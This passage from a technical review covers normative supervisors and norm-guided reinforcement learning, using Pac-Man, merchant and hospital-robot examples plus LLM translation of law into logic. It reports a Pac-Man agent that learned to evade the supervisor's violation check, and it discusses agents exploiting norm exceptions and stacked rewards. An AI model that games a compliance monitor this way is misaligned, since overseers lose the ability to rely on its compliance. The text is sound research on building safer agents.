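"Danger" stands for cells that they chose by hand. Further rules establish when Pac-Man is one step from such a cell and when a ghost is near it, and a strategy rule for each direction turns the prohibition into a ban on a move:

north-range-danger, ghost-near-danger, O(¬enter-danger) ⇒_O ¬north

After this repair, the supervisor still has no information about power pellets or the order in which the game updates its state. The repair just keeps Pac-Man away from the places where that information could matter, and only while a ghost is close.

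The table gives the results for the hungry policy. Before the longer test, the researchers increased the training from 100 games to 250.

| Norm base | Games played | Games won | Mean score | Blue ghosts eaten per game | Orange ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| vegetarian | 100 | 94% | 1413.8 | 0.01 | 0.79 |
| vegetarian with avoid | 100 | 87% | 1336.2 | 0 | 0.88 |
| vegetarian | 1,000 | 89.3% | 1343.8 | 0 | 0.79 |
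| vegetarian with avoid | 1,000 | 90.1% | 1361.06 | 0 | 0.81 |

In 2021 the group reported that the new rule had eliminated violations. Pac-Man had eaten one blue ghost in 100 games without the rule and none in 100 games with it. But if he ate an average of one blue ghost per 100 games, he would eat none in more than a third of 100-game runs. In the longer test he ate no blue ghosts even without the rule, so the experiments didn't show that the rule prevented any violations. The rule had also seemed to reduce wins by seven games in a hundred, but that difference disappeared in the longer test.

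Neufeld and colleagues attribute the clean record to the extra training. For example, one of the traps is a dead end with no food, so a better player has no need to enter it. They conclude that a poorly trained agent is useful for finding gaps because it enters states that a well-trained one avoids. They still recommend the rule as extra security, which is reasonable because further training can change a policy's good behavior.

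### What broader bans cost

Since ghosts become edible only after Pac-Man eats a power pellet, a ban on power pellets should protect both ghosts. The researchers added two such bans to the vegan norm base. The "cautious" version marks the cells that hold power pellets as dangerous, and the "over-cautious" version marks three-by-four-cell regions around the pellets. Both apply whether or not a ghost is nearby.

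| Norm base | Games won | Mean score | Ghosts eaten in 1,000 games |
|---|---|---|---|
| vegan | 90.7% | 1209.86 | 43 |
| vegan, cautious | 13.9% | 28.36 | 0 |
| vegan, over-cautious | 0% | −174.95 | 0 |

The over-cautious version could not win, because the forbidden regions contain food that Pac-Man has to eat. The cautious version could have won every game, since he does not need the power pellets. But the forbidden cells created four new places where a ghost could trap him, and he let the ghost catch him there rather than step onto a pellet. He also sometimes stood still because the supervisor had removed his best move. Compared with the plain vegan ban, the cautious version ate 43 fewer ghosts and lost 768 more games, or about 18 more losses for each ghost not eaten.

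A hospital could make the same mistake. If a ward went into quarantine just as the robot entered, the hospital might forbid the robot to enter any ward that could go into quarantine. Since any ward could, this would ban the robot from all of them. A ban that applied only while the infection-control team was at the door would be closer to the vegetarian repair. Neufeld and colleagues warn that people may not always be able to find a coherent, workable rule of this kind, and that an agent able to plan ahead would need fewer of them.

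### Changing only the ranking

Some owners cannot change the rules. A hospital must follow public-health law as written, but it may have some say in which rule prevails when two conflict. Governatori and colleagues start their work on revising preferences from the same observation about lawyers, who cannot rewrite the law for a client but can argue that one norm outranks another.

In one example, Italian law allowed assisted reproduction only for sterile couples. A couple who both had cystic fibrosis could conceive, but wanted the treatment so that their child would be healthy. The Italian court ranked the statute above the standard medical practice of fifteen European countries, and the European Court of Human Rights reversed that ranking. The formal version keeps the same facts and rules but reverses one entry in the ranking, which changes the conclusion from "not a candidate for treatment"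 to "candidate".

Governatori and colleagues distinguish three changes that an edit to the ranking can make. All three are possible at the ward door:

- **Remove a conclusion.** An alarm obliges the robot to enter a closed ward because r2 > r1. If the hospital deletes this entry, the robot may enter or stay out.
- **Reverse a conclusion.** If the hospital replaces the entry with r1 > r2, the robot must stay out.
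- **Add a conclusion.** During an alarm in a quarantined ward, r2 and r3 block each other. If the hospital adds r3 > r2, the robot must stay out.

These results concern the plain logic, without obligations or defeaters, and assume a fixed set of facts. The comparison of opposing rules works the same way for obligations, but a hospital also has to consider its defeaters and every other state in which both rules apply.

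### What else r3 > r2 changes

The norm base, including the doctor's-order rule r4 and its entry r4 > r3, has four labels and sixteen kinds of state. An entry that ranks r3 against r2 can matter only where both rules apply, which is in the four kinds of state with an alarm and a quarantine. The table compares the two possible entries.

| Labels besides alarm and quarantine | No new entry | With r3 > r2 | With r2 > r3 |
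|---|---|---|---|
| none | neither | forbidden | obligatory |
| escort | neither | neither | obligatory |
| order | obligatory | obligatory | obligatory |
| order, escort | obligatory | obligatory | obligatory |

So r3 > r2 changes the verdict on entering only in the state the hospital wanted to fix. The three quarantine rows that stay the same, even though the quarantine now outranks the alarm, are worth re-examining.

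If the robot has an escort, the defeater d1 still blocks both prohibitions, so the robot may enter an infectious ward during an alarm unless the hospital also adds r3 > d1.

With a doctor's order, r4 defeats r3 and r2 still defeats r1, so the robot must enter. This holds even though r3 outranks r2, because team defeat requires only that each prohibition lose to some applicable rule. An alarm that cannot override a quarantine by itself therefore still affects the outcome when there is a doctor's order. With the order but no alarm, the robot is free to choose whether to enter.

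The new prohibition can also change what other norms require. If the norm base contains the rule O(¬enter), enter ⇒_O chime, a robot that enters during an alarm and a quarantine now has to sound its chime. Governatori and colleagues give an abstract example in which one way of establishing a conclusion takes a single new entry but alters the status of five statements, while another takes two entries but alters only three. The smallest edit to the list therefore doesn't always have the fewest consequences. In a norm base of this size, a program can compute the verdicts for all sixteen states before and after an edit and show the differences to whoever proposed it.

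Suppose the hospital also wants the robot to stay out when an alarm, a quarantine and a doctor's order coincide. Governatori and colleagues describe two ways to reverse a conclusion that a team of rules supports:

1. Let one rule beat the whole team. The hospital replaces r4 > r3 with r3 > r4 and adds r3 > r2, so the quarantine rule defeats both reasons for entering.
2. Set one team against the other. The hospital reverses both original entries, which gives r1 > r2 and r3 > r4.

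They point out that the first method usually needs fewer changes, but that the revision has to start again if a later rule defeats the single winning rule. The second method needs only a local repair in that case. In the ward door example, however, the second method does serious harm because the entry r1 > r2 also applies when there is no quarantine, so an alarm would no longer get the robot into an ordinary closed ward.

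### When no ranking will do

Changing the ranking of the rules cannot add a reason that they do not contain. At a closed ward with no labels present, only r1 applies, so no ranking can lift the prohibition. If the hospital wants the robot to enter, it has to write another rule.

If a chain of rules leads to the desired conclusion without relying on both a statement and its opposite, ranking each rule in the chain above all the rules that oppose it will establish that conclusion. The new ranking may also change many other conclusions.

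A conclusion can be impossible to remove even when every step towards it can be challenged. Suppose the robot must be quiet if patients are resting in a ward, and also if an inspection is under way. The norm base includes both conditions as default assumptions. The first assumption fails if the ward is unoccupied, and the second fails if the ward is occupied. The norm base also contains one defeasible rule for "occupied" and one for "unoccupied". However the hospital ranks the rules, at least one reason for quiet survives, because defeating both would require the ward to be occupied and unoccupied at once.

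Governatori and colleagues prove that deciding whether a change of ranking can alter a given conclusion is NP-complete. A program can check a proposed ranking quickly, by running the logic once with it, but no known method finds a suitable ranking quickly in every case.

To show that finding a ranking can be hard, they translate a standard hard problem, 3-SAT, into a set of rules. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "x or not-y or z", and the problem is to find values of true and false that satisfy all of them. The translation works as follows:

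1. For every literal in the formula, write a rule that asserts it, such as ⇒ x or ⇒ ¬x. Ranking one of these two above the other corresponds to choosing a value for x.
2. For each clause i, write rules from each of its three literals to a new atom cᵢ, which stands for "clause i is satisfied".
3. Add the opposing rule ⇒ ¬cᵢ, and a rule ¬cᵢ ⇒ p.

If at least one literal in a clause holds, that literal's rule blocks ¬cᵢ. The conclusion p disappears only if ¬cᵢ is blocked for every clause, which requires truth values that satisfy the whole formula. A fast method for deciding whether a ranking can remove p would therefore also be a fast method for 3-SAT.

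The supervisor runs as fast as before because it uses a ranking already chosen. Choosing that ranking is difficult for the people who edit the norm base. At the ward door, r1 and r3 each conflict with both r2 and r4, which makes four pairs. Editors can rank each pair either way or leave it unranked, so there are 81 possible lists, two of them cyclic. With twenty pairs, there are about 3.5 billion. The hospital also needs a single ranking that works in every state, but the theorem covers only one set of facts.

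### Drafting rules with language models

Each repair so far required someone who could write the logic. Such people are scarce, and the work is slow. According to Horner, Mateis and colleagues (2025), in *From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs*, anecdotal reports from large projects suggest that an experienced coder can formalise only four or five pages of law a day. They tested whether large language models could do the work instead.

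The researchers used the complaint-handling part of Australia's Telecommunications Consumer Protections Code. One model cut the text into short passages, and various models then translated 22 of these into rules, following step-by-step instructions and three worked examples. They compared the output with 52 rules that human experts had written for the same passages.

OpenAI's GPT-4o gave the best overall result after additional training on 44 other passages from the code. Of the 45 rules it produced, 36 (80%) matched an expert rule in both conditions and conclusion, and it found 69% of the experts' rules. Without the additional training, 32 of its 47 rules matched. For an earlier system based on hand-written parsing rules, the two percentages were 59% and 67%, but its developers counted the expert rules differently, so the figures are not directly comparable. All the models date from 2025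 or earlier, and newer ones may well do better.

In the final comparison, the models never confused obligations, permissions and prohibitions, but they made more mistakes with conditions. Without additional training, GPT-4o wrote 42 rules whose conclusion matched an expert rule, and ten of these had the wrong conditions. Horner and colleagues also describe rules that used "and" where the law says "or", and rules about events that the law does not mention. When they gave the models a list of terms from earlier passages, the models reused more of those terms, but often in the wrong place.

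None of the scores counts missed exceptions separately, and the study's main example of an omission is a missing ban. The code lets a supplier close a complaint only if the customer consents or the supplier has followed certain clauses. One model translated all the exceptions but left out the general ban on closing complaints. For a supervisor that filters out forbidden actions, this is worse than missing an exception, because the supervisor permits every closure while the norm base still appears to cover the subject. A missing exception makes the agent too strict, and somebody will probably complain.

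Another draft included the ban but listed the absence of every exception among its conditions. The researchers marked these extra conditions as unnecessary, since the permissions already override the ban. The conditions could also be unsafe in a supervisor, because the ban would apply only if the supervisor could prove that the customer had *not* consented. A missing record of consent could then let the agent close the complaint.

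Neither the instructions nor the scoring criteria mention the superiority relation, so a translation could get full marks without ranking any rules. One of the three worked examples in the instructions contains a rule against disclosing personal information and a rule that requires disclosure when the industry ombudsman requests it. Without a ranking, the two rules block each other, and a supplier that receives such a request has no duty to answer it.

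The expert rules are also fallible. They omit a duty towards customers who ask for urgent treatment, and the models that included it lost marks. Horner and colleagues also cite an experiment in which three experienced coders independently formalised parts of Australia's Copyright Act. Only about 3% of their rules had the same meaning, rising to between 26% and 53% after the coders agreed on a common vocabulary. A model that matches the expert rules 80% of the time has therefore learned one team's reading of the law, partly from that team's own examples.

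Work from 2026 gives the models more structure or adds human checks. *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation* (2026) has a model spell out the unstated context of a traffic rule before formalising it, although in Prolog rather than defeasible deontic logic. *GDPR Auto-Formalization with AI Agents and Human Verification* (2026) combines AI agents with human checking to formalise Europe's data-protection law. A human checking a supervisor's rules would also have to examine how they interact. Even if every rule about alarms and quarantines were translated faithfully, the robot could still have no instruction when both kinds applied.

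## Training the policy on the supervisor's verdicts

Better rules cannot help an agent that has legally reached a point where every option breaks a rule. Neufeld's self-driving car breaks no rule until it reaches the private road at the end of the one-way street, and by then the supervisor can only choose between two violations. The car could have gone another way if it had taken the norms into account when it planned its route.

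The policy learns its Q-values with every action available, so its plan doesn't account for the actions the supervisor later filters out. In Neufeld's smallest test, Pac-Man plays on a five-by-three grid with one ghost. He won 68.5% of his games without a supervisor. When the supervisor enforced a ban on eating the ghost, he never ate it, but he won only 46.6%.

### Learning with the filter switched on

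One remedy is to run the filter during training as well, so that the agent learns under the restrictions it will later face. Neufeld tried this in the 2023 dissertation and found it largely ineffective.

When the filter was turned off after training, Pac-Man ate 0.478 ghosts per game. All Q-values start at zero, and Pac-Man had never tried the forbidden moves, so their values stayed at zero. In states where every permitted move had a negative value, a forbidden move had the highest value.

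With the filter also on during play, Pac-Man still ate 0.138 ghosts per game, and the supervisor reported no violations. He had learned to earn points for eating ghosts undetected by stepping onto the power pellet at the same moment as the ghost. The vegetarian tests had accidentally revealed this gap in the rules. After Neufeld also banned the pellet's cell, Pac-Man ate no ghosts and won 81.2% of his games.

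A gap in the norm base is more dangerous during training than afterwards. A finished policy may occasionally encounter the gap, but a learning agent will return to it whenever doing so increases its reward.

### A separate reward for compliance

Norm-guided reinforcement learning, which Neufeld introduced in 2022, leaves every action available and penalises the non-compliant ones. After each training step, the supervisor checks the action and supplies a second reward:

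R_N(s, a) = p if a is non-compliant in s, and 0 otherwise

Here p is a fixed negative number. The agent learns two sets of Q-values. Q_x estimates the future reward for its ordinary task, and Q_N estimates the future penalties. In each state, the agent makes a lexicographic choice, which works like alphabetical order, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same:

1. Keep the actions with the highest Q_N.
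2. Among these, take the one with the highest Q_x.

Suppose the car is at a junction, p is −1 and the discount factor γ is 0.9. Turning left is legal, and so is the next move, but the third move must break a rule. Q_N for turning left is therefore 0.9² × (−1) = −0.81. Turning right leads to no violation, so its Q_N is 0. The car turns right even if turning left has the higher Q_x, whereas the filter would have allowed both turns.

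Neufeld also proves that the size of the penalty does not affect which policies are maximally compliant, meaning that they collect the least total penalty possible from every state. The proof is short:

1. For any policy, let C(s) be the expected number of non-compliant steps from state s onwards, with later steps discounted.
2. Every such step costs p, so the policy's expected penalty from s is p × C(s).
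3. Since p is negative, the policies with the best value are those with the lowest C(s), whether p is −1 or −1,000.

Designers who use the lexicographic choice can therefore set p to −1. This result assumes the same penalty for every non-compliant step, and it does not settle how to trade compliance against the ordinary task. Neufeld tested a second method that adds the two values, as Q_x + w × Q_N, where w is a positive weight. If w stays fixed, doubling the penalty doubles the importance of compliance, so the size of the penalty matters again, and choosing it is equivalent to choosing w. The size also matters when norms carry separate penalties. In their 2026 work on a Pac-Man who must both eat and spare ghosts, Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler had to search for penalties that balanced the two norms.

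The table compares the approaches on the small grid. The two norm-guided methods learned the same policy, so they share a row.

| What the agent learned from | Filter during play | Games won | Mean score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| points | no | 68.5% | 441.71 | 0.851 |
| points | yes | 46.6% | 25.22 | 0 |
| points, with the filter on | yes | 80.5% | 417.41 | 0.138 |
| points and penalties | no | 82.0% | 433.74 | 0.142 |
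| points and penalties | yes | 86.3% | 448.23 | 0.001 |

Penalties alone prevented most violations but far from all. Combining them with the filter prevented nearly all and also won the most games.

In the larger maze with two ghosts, Pac-Man ate 34 ghosts in 1,000 games with penalties alone, 43 with the filter alone and 21 with both. The difference between 34 and 43 could easily be chance, but the difference between 43 and 21 is more convincing. These agents used the weighted sum. With Q-values estimated from features, the lexicographic choice made Pac-Man stay where he started, because any move carried some risk of a violation.

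### Why the merchant fights

The travelling merchant example shows a flaw in this scheme. The merchant crosses a map to a market, collecting wood and ore to sell there, and every move must bring him closer to the market. On Neufeld's map, he has to pass through the first dangerous area but can avoid the second. Under the "pacifist" norm base, he should unload his goods when bandits attack him in the first area, and go around the second.

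After norm-guided training, he went around the second area, although the route through it was more profitable. In the first area, however, he fought.

Once he is in danger, every action is non-compliant, so fighting and unloading each incur one penalty. Both also end the attack, so they have the same Q_N. He then chooses by Q_x, which is higher for fighting because he keeps his goods. The contrary-to-duty obligation to negotiate has no effect on what he learns.

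The same would happen in any deadlock. The hospital robot that must either block a resuscitation team or make noise and leave tracks would receive the same penalty for either option, so its choice would depend on which was faster.

### Adding the violation count

Larger penalties for worse violations would separate fighting from unloading, but they would bring back the question of size. The 2024 paper instead adds the violation count as a tie-breaker between the two sets of Q-values:

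1. Keep the actions with the highest Q_N.
2. Among these, keep the ones with the fewest violations in the current state.
3. Among these, keep the ones with the highest Q_x, and choose at random if several remain.

Step 2 removes fighting because it breaks two norms, while unloading breaks one. Counting the violations takes no extra run of the theorem prover, because the run that determines the penalty also supplies the count.

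With this policy, the merchant unloaded in the first area and avoided the second. Neufeld then tried a map with four dangerous areas, where avoiding the second would force the merchant through two more. The merchant chose to enter the second area and unloaded there. A filter that looks at one move at a time cannot accept one dangerous area to avoid two others. Neufeld shows only one learned route for each map, so the results show that the method can work but not how reliably.

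Whether one violation now is an acceptable trade for avoiding two later depends on the norms. Few hospitals would let a robot enter one quarantined ward today to avoid entering two next week. Discounting also makes the trade depend on how far away the later violations are. With γ = 0.9, two violations eight steps away count as 2 × 0.43 = 0.86, less than one violation now.

The order of the steps creates another problem. Neufeld describes the policy as minimising the expected number of violations, but Q_N counts non-compliant time steps, so a time step that breaks five norms receives the same penalty as one that breaks a single norm. The violation count matters only when two actions have the same Q_N, as they do for the merchant. Suppose instead that the bandits needed two turns to accept his goods. Counting only these turns, Q_N would be −1 for fighting and −1 − 0.9 = −1.9 for negotiating.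 Step 1 would remove negotiation before the agent compared the violation counts, and the merchant would fight again.

Training is much faster with the normative filter, a precomputed table of violation counts, than with the supervisor. For 3,000 episodes, Neufeld reports 4,542 milliseconds with the supervisor and 21 with the table, and the saving is about 99.5% for every length of training tested. The absolute times look doubtful, because 21 milliseconds for 3,000 episodes is about seven microseconds for a whole journey across the map. The unit may be seconds instead. The percentage saving does not depend on the unit, but it comes from a norm base that mentions only two labels.

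### Putting the count into the penalty

*Normative Compliance in Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Schiehl, 2023), a master's thesis from the same university, makes the penalty equal to the number of violations. An action that breaks two norms gets a penalty of 2, so Q_N estimates total violations and the agent needs no separate tie-breaker. With the slow bandits, the penalty would be 2 for fighting and 1.9 for negotiating, so the merchant would negotiate, but by a narrow margin. Multiplying all the penalties by the same number still doesn't change which policies are best. The method assumes that two violations are exactly twice as bad as one, whatever the norms are.

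Schiehl's other change lets the lexicographic choice work with neural networks. A network's estimates are seldom exactly equal, so allowing only the actions with the highest Q_N would leave the ordinary task with almost no influence. Schiehl therefore keeps every action whose Q_N is within a set tolerance of the best. The drawback is that an agent may now accept slightly more expected violations in return for points.

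Schiehl trained five copies of each agent for 19,000 games on the small grid and tested each copy on 1,000. The table gives averages per copy, and the times include testing.

| Type of agent | Learned from | Games won | Ghosts eaten in 1,000 games | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| table of Q-values | points | 81.8% | 586 | 4 minutes |
| table of Q-values | points and penalties | 95.5% | 37 | 16 minutes |
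| neural network | points | 94.5% | 993 | 40 minutes |
| neural network | points and penalties | 95.0% | 1 | 7.8 hours |

Four of the five norm-trained networks ate no ghosts, without any filter during play. The agents with tables had eaten 118 ghosts after 9,000 games of training, close to the 142 in Neufeld's test of the same length. Many of the ghosts still eaten in Neufeld's test were therefore probably due to too little training. Schiehl's agents were less successful in a more complex environment. The results also cannot show whether agents learn overrides, because the norm base behind the table contains a single duty, to be "benevolent", and no ranking between norms.

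### What happens to an override during training

An override affects the policy only by removing a penalty. When an alarm sounds at the closed ward, r2 defeats r1, so the robot receives no penalty for entering and one penalty for waiting. A robot that experiences this often enough will learn to enter.

In a simple test on the small grid, Neufeld added an explicit permission to eat the ghost, which cancelled the ban. After retraining, Pac-Man's results were identical to those of the agent trained on points alone.

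In the larger maze, the norm base protected both ghosts, and Neufeld added a permission to eat only the blue one. The trained agent ate about as few blue ghosts as orange ones (18 and 17 in 1,000 games). Its features recorded how many ghosts were nearby but not their colours, so it could not learn an exception for one colour. A filtered agent with the same features ate 831 blue ghosts and no orange ones, because the supervisor applied the exception for it. When Neufeld gave the trained agent separate features for each colour, it ate 813 blue ghosts and 20 orange ones. Designers therefore have to write the exception correctly and also ensure that the agent can perceive whatever the exception depends on.

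Training can also make an agent seek out exceptions. The defeater d1 lets the robot into a closed ward when it has a staff escort. If a route through the ward saves time, a robot trained on penalties could learn to wait by the door until a nurse walks past and then follow her in, complying with the norms at every step. Neufeld considers a small penalty for breaking an overridden norm, to discourage agents from creating such conflicts, but sees no reason to penalise a parent who speeds to save a dying child. How to tell the two kinds of case apart remains an open question in the 2022 paper.

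The policy learns nothing from the supervisor's verdicts about how to resolve an unranked conflict. During an alarm in a quarantined ward, entering, waiting and taking the detour all have zero violations, so the robot gets no penalty for any of them. However often it meets this situation, it learns only which action is fastest.

### States that training never reached

The filter applies the norm base to whatever state the agent is in, even one it has never visited. A trained policy has only its estimates, and if these are stored in a table, the values for an unvisited state are still at their initial zero. Neufeld warns that the agent will then treat every action in that state as compliant, a particular risk in large environments.

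Agents that estimate values from features can make a different mistake. Suppose the robot's estimate for each action is a constant plus one weight for "alarm" and one for "quarantine". It has trained with no label, with an alarm and with a quarantine, but never with both together. Ignoring future penalties, the values are:

| Labels that hold | Enter | Wait or detour |
|---|---|---|
| none | −1 | 0 |
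| quarantine | −1 | 0 |
| alarm | 0 | −1 |
| both, as the robot estimates it | 0 | −1 |
| both, under the hospital's original norm base | 0 | 0 |
| both, if the hospital has added r3 > r2 | −1 | 0 |

In training, an alarm always changed the values, but a quarantine never did because the ward was closed anyway. The robot therefore gives "quarantine" a weight of zero and enters the infectious ward, as if the hospital had ranked r2 above r3. It does this even if the hospital has added an entry ranking r3 above r2, because that entry made no difference in any training state. A neural network might extrapolate differently, but it would have no better information about the ranking.

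Training on every combination of relevant labels would remove the problem. A simulator could produce all of these combinations for a ward door, but the designers would have to include the ones that nobody expects.

### Changing the rules and finding the reasons

With a filter, a new entry in the ranking takes effect at the next step, whereas a trained policy keeps following the old ranking until its owners retrain it. Neufeld suggests that the filter can prevent unnecessary violations in the meantime.

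The reasons for an action are also harder to recover. A Q_N of −0.81 means that the agent expects about 0.81 discounted violations, but it doesn't show which norms the agent expects to break or which rules have overridden others. Running the supervisor again can show that an action broke a norm, but, as Neufeld notes, it doesn't explain why the agent learned to choose that action.

As a partial remedy, Neufeld proposes a reporting module that reruns the supervisor whenever the agent chooses an action with a violation count above zero. The module would list the count for every available action and could attach the full theory. It would have recorded the merchant's fight. But it would miss the alarm in the quarantined ward, because unranked norms produce a count of zero, and it would also miss any state whose count is zero only because training never reached it.

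Running the filter on top of a trained policy fixes several of these problems. The filter applies the current ranking in every state, whatever the policy has learned, and its log records the rules behind each decision. This combination also did best in Neufeld's tests. However, the filter returns only the actions with the fewest violations at that moment. Training can teach the agent to break one norm now to prevent several violations later, but the filter will remove that action whenever a compliant one is available.

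## Other ways to settle the same conflicts

When an alarm sounds in a quarantined ward, r2 requires the robot to enter, r3 forbids it, and neither rule is ranked above the other. The supervisor and the policy trained on its verdicts both let the robot do whatever is fastest. Several other methods are meant to settle such conflicts, and each can be tested on the same ward. The hospital has rules r1, r2 and r3, and has decided only that an alarm outranks a routine closure. The robot's Q-values are still 8.18 for entering, 5 for waiting and 3 for the detour.

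### A weight for every norm

Kasenberg and Scheutz (2018), in *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, write norms in linear temporal logic, which extends propositional logic to sequences of states with operators such as G ("at every step"). The quarantine rule becomes G(quarantine → ¬inside) and the alarm rule becomes G(alarm → inside). Every norm also has a positive weight. A robot that cannot satisfy all its norms may suspend some, and each suspended norm adds a penalty equal to its weight for each time step it is suspended, with later steps discounted. A planner looks for the behaviour with the lowest total penalty.

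Their test bed was a simulated vacuum robot with four norms: keep the rooms clean (weight 1), avoid damage to yourself (200), do not let humans come to harm (40,000), and do not interrupt people who are talking (5). In one scenario, broken glass is on the floor and a person in the next room is on the phone. Vacuuming up the glass damages the robot, which carries a penalty of 200. The robot can instead warn the person and then leave the glass there forever. The call has a 0.8 chance of still going on when the robot arrives, so with γ = 0.99 the expected penalty for this option is 5 × 0.99 × 0.8 + 1/(1 − 0.99) = 103.96. This is less than 200, so the robot goes to warn the person, even if that interrupts the call.

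That seems sensible, but it depends on the discount factor. With γ = 0.995, the penalty for leaving the glass would be about 204, and the robot would damage itself to clean the floor. A trivial violation that lasts long enough can outweigh a serious one, so no norm has strict priority. Kasenberg and Scheutz call the discounting of future wrongs debatable and leave a strict ordering of norms to future work.

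The hospital cannot leave r2 and r3 uncompared, because each needs a weight. Suppose both get 2, and r1 gets 1 so that an alarm outweighs a routine closure. Entering breaks both r1 and r3, so the penalty is 3 for each step inside. The penalty for staying out is 2 for each step the alarm lasts. In defeasible deontic logic, r1 would no longer apply once r2 had defeated it, but here its weight still counts.

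The outcome therefore depends on how long the alarm would last without a delivery. If a delivery takes two steps and ends an alarm that would otherwise last ten, entering costs about 6 and staying out about 19, so the robot enters. If the alarm would stop by itself after two steps, staying out costs about 4, so the robot waits. Comparing these costs is a better basis for the choice than delivery speed, but it requires information about how long alarms last, and the method assumes complete knowledge of the environment's probabilities. If the costs are equal, the planner keeps both options and a reward-based algorithm can choose between them, so delivery time can affect the choice again.

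The method also scales badly, since the planner decides at each step whether to keep or suspend each norm. With three actions, there are 24 combinations for three norms and more than three million for twenty.

### Levels of importance

Hatschka and colleagues use answer set programming, in which a solver searches for sets of statements, called answer sets, that satisfy a program's rules. In their program, each candidate answer set specifies which actions are obligatory, which are forbidden and which the agent takes. The rules exclude any candidate in which an action is both obligatory and forbidden, or obligatory but not taken. They encode norms as weak constraints, which an answer set can break for a penalty. Each weak constraint has a weight and a level. The solver minimises the total weight of broken constraints at the highest level first, then at the next level down, so no number of lower-level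 violations can outweigh one at a higher level.

One of their examples is Plato's dilemma, in which a woman has promised to meet a friend for dinner but must take her child to hospital. The duty to help the child is at level 3, the promise is at level 2, and a further constraint rules out doing both. The only optimal answer set contains the duty to help. A superiority relation could not settle this case directly, because "meet" and "help" are not opposites. Levels would also get the robot out of the resuscitation team's way in the narrow corridor, if the hospital put the norm about making way above the norms about noise and tracks.

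The quarantined ward is more awkward. Hatschka and colleagues give a procedure for turning preferences into levels:

1. Put every norm that outranks no other norm at level 2.
2. Set those norms aside, and put every norm that now outranks no other at level 3.
3. Continue until every norm has a level.

The hospital's only preference is r2 over r1. Rules r1 and r3 outrank nothing, so they go to level 2, and r2 goes to level 3. The robot must therefore enter the quarantined ward, even though the hospital never compared alarms with quarantines. Rule r2 ends up above r3 only because it outranks r1.

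The hospital could instead assign the levels by hand. The table shows how much depends on them, with every weight set to 1.

| Levels | Result during an alarm and a quarantine |
|---|---|
| r2 at 3; r1 and r3 at 2 | the robot must enter |
| r2 and r3 at 3; r1 at 2 | the robot must stay out |
| r2 and r3 at 3; r1 at 2, with an exception for alarms | two equally good answer sets, one for each side |

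In the second row, r2 and r3 cancel out at level 3, and the routine closure breaks the tie. The third row is a true tie, so the supervisor would need another rule to choose.

Hatschka and colleagues acknowledge that their encoding makes all obligations comparable, and that some norm systems may need solutions that cannot be compared. They also find it cumbersome to encode duties to maintain a condition, such as keeping a child dry, which may require keeping the child indoors before it rains.

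### The latest statement wins

Olson and colleagues settle conflicts by date. Suppose the hospital issued r1 in 2024, r2 in 2025 and r3 in 2026. Their first theorem covers r2 and r3, and its proof runs as follows:

1. In 2025 the hospital states that entering is obligatory in an alarm.
2. In 2026 it states that entering is impermissible under quarantine.
3. An impermissible act is not obligatory, so the 2026 statement also denies any obligation to enter under quarantine.
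4. A prohibition carries over to more specific situations, so this one covers an alarm during a quarantine.
5. The 2025 obligation would carry over to that situation too, but the later denial in step 3 defeats it.

The robot stays out. The hospital has to supply only the rules' dates, but it cannot add anything else because the calculus cannot express the priority r2 > r1. An alarm overrides the closure only because the alarm rule is newer.

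As written, the axioms also cause a problem when a hospital publishes its whole rulebook on one day. A contrary statement defeats any statement made earlier or at the same time, so contrary statements published together defeat each other. The axioms then imply nothing about entering, even during an alarm at an ordinary closed ward.

Eleven more theorems cover other combinations of obligations, prohibitions and optional acts. They support the claim of Olson and colleagues that the specificity principle is a "red herring". The argument depends on inheritance between acts. Obligations pass up to more general acts, so someone who must help cook must cook. Prohibitions pass down to more specific acts, so someone who must not cook must not cook vegetables. "You must cook on Monday" and "you cannot cook vegetables in the morning" therefore do not conflict, and the more specific statement holds whichever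 came first. When two statements do conflict, the later one prevails, so "helping cook is optional" is an exception to "you cannot cook" only if the speaker says it later.

When a relative gives instructions in a kitchen, a later blanket ban probably cancels an earlier exception, but this is less plausible for a rulebook. A hospital that reissues a closure notice presumably does not mean to abolish its alarm procedure, and the specificity principle would preserve that procedure.

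Inheritance also reintroduces the gentle-murder puzzle. Suppose someone says "do not murder" and later says "if you murder, murder gently". Murdering gently is a way of murdering, and the second statement is newer, so the axioms imply that anyone who is murdering is obligated to murder. Olson and colleagues present proofs but no experiments.

### Penalties for violated formulas

In 2019 De Giacomo and colleagues introduced the restraining bolt, which gives a learning agent extra reward when its history satisfies certain temporal formulas. Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024), in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, found that this works badly for conditional norms. An agent satisfies "at a tree, do not extract wood" wherever there is no tree, so it earns the reward without doing anything in particular and learns to delay. In their worked example, with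 γ = 0.9, the reward must exceed 103 for a travelling merchant to obey the norm, but it must stay below 60 or he will remain among bandits to collect it, so no value works.

They therefore penalise violations instead. Each norm has a formula describing its violation, and a small automaton tracks the agent's history and triggers a penalty whenever the formula comes true. The automaton then resets, so a second violation is penalised too. A merchant with a pacifist norm base is penalised 5 for being in a dangerous area and another 120 if he fails to unload when attacked. After 5,000 episodes of training, he unloaded in the dangerous area he could not avoid and went around the other one. Another merchant learned to reach the market before sunset, a kind of deadline the supervisor's one-step check does not cover.

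In the quarantined ward, suppose breaking r2 or r3 carries a penalty of 100 and an exception cancels r1 during alarms. Ignoring future penalties, entering is worth 8.18 − 100 and waiting is worth 5 − 100, so the robot enters. If the hospital raises the quarantine penalty to 102, entering is worth −93.82 and waiting −95, so the robot still enters. It waits only if the quarantine penalty exceeds the other by more than the 3.18 points that entering gains. The designers therefore have to fit the penalties to the rewards as well as the norms, and Neufeld and colleagues found theirs by trial and error.

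An exception in this system is a reward that cancels a penalty, and it can be more precise than the defeater d1. A reward for entering a closed ward with an escort cancels the closure penalty but not the quarantine penalty. However, such rewards add up. Suppose entering a closed ward carries a penalty of 100 points, and the hospital cancels it once for alarms and once for escorts. An escorted robot that enters during an alarm then receives −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 points, and could learn to seek out such occasions. The experiments used only one exception, which let the merchant cut wood if he carried none, so this problem could not arise in them. The hospital could avoid it by limiting the second reward to cases with an escort and no alarm.

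Neufeld and colleagues planned two improvements. Multi-objective learning, which keeps a separate value for each goal, could calculate the smallest penalties that ensure compliance. A lexicographic ordering of the norms could resolve conflicts between them. The hospital would still have to choose the order, but if it put r3 before r2, the robot would stay out no matter how much time it lost.

### Can temporal logic express an obligation?

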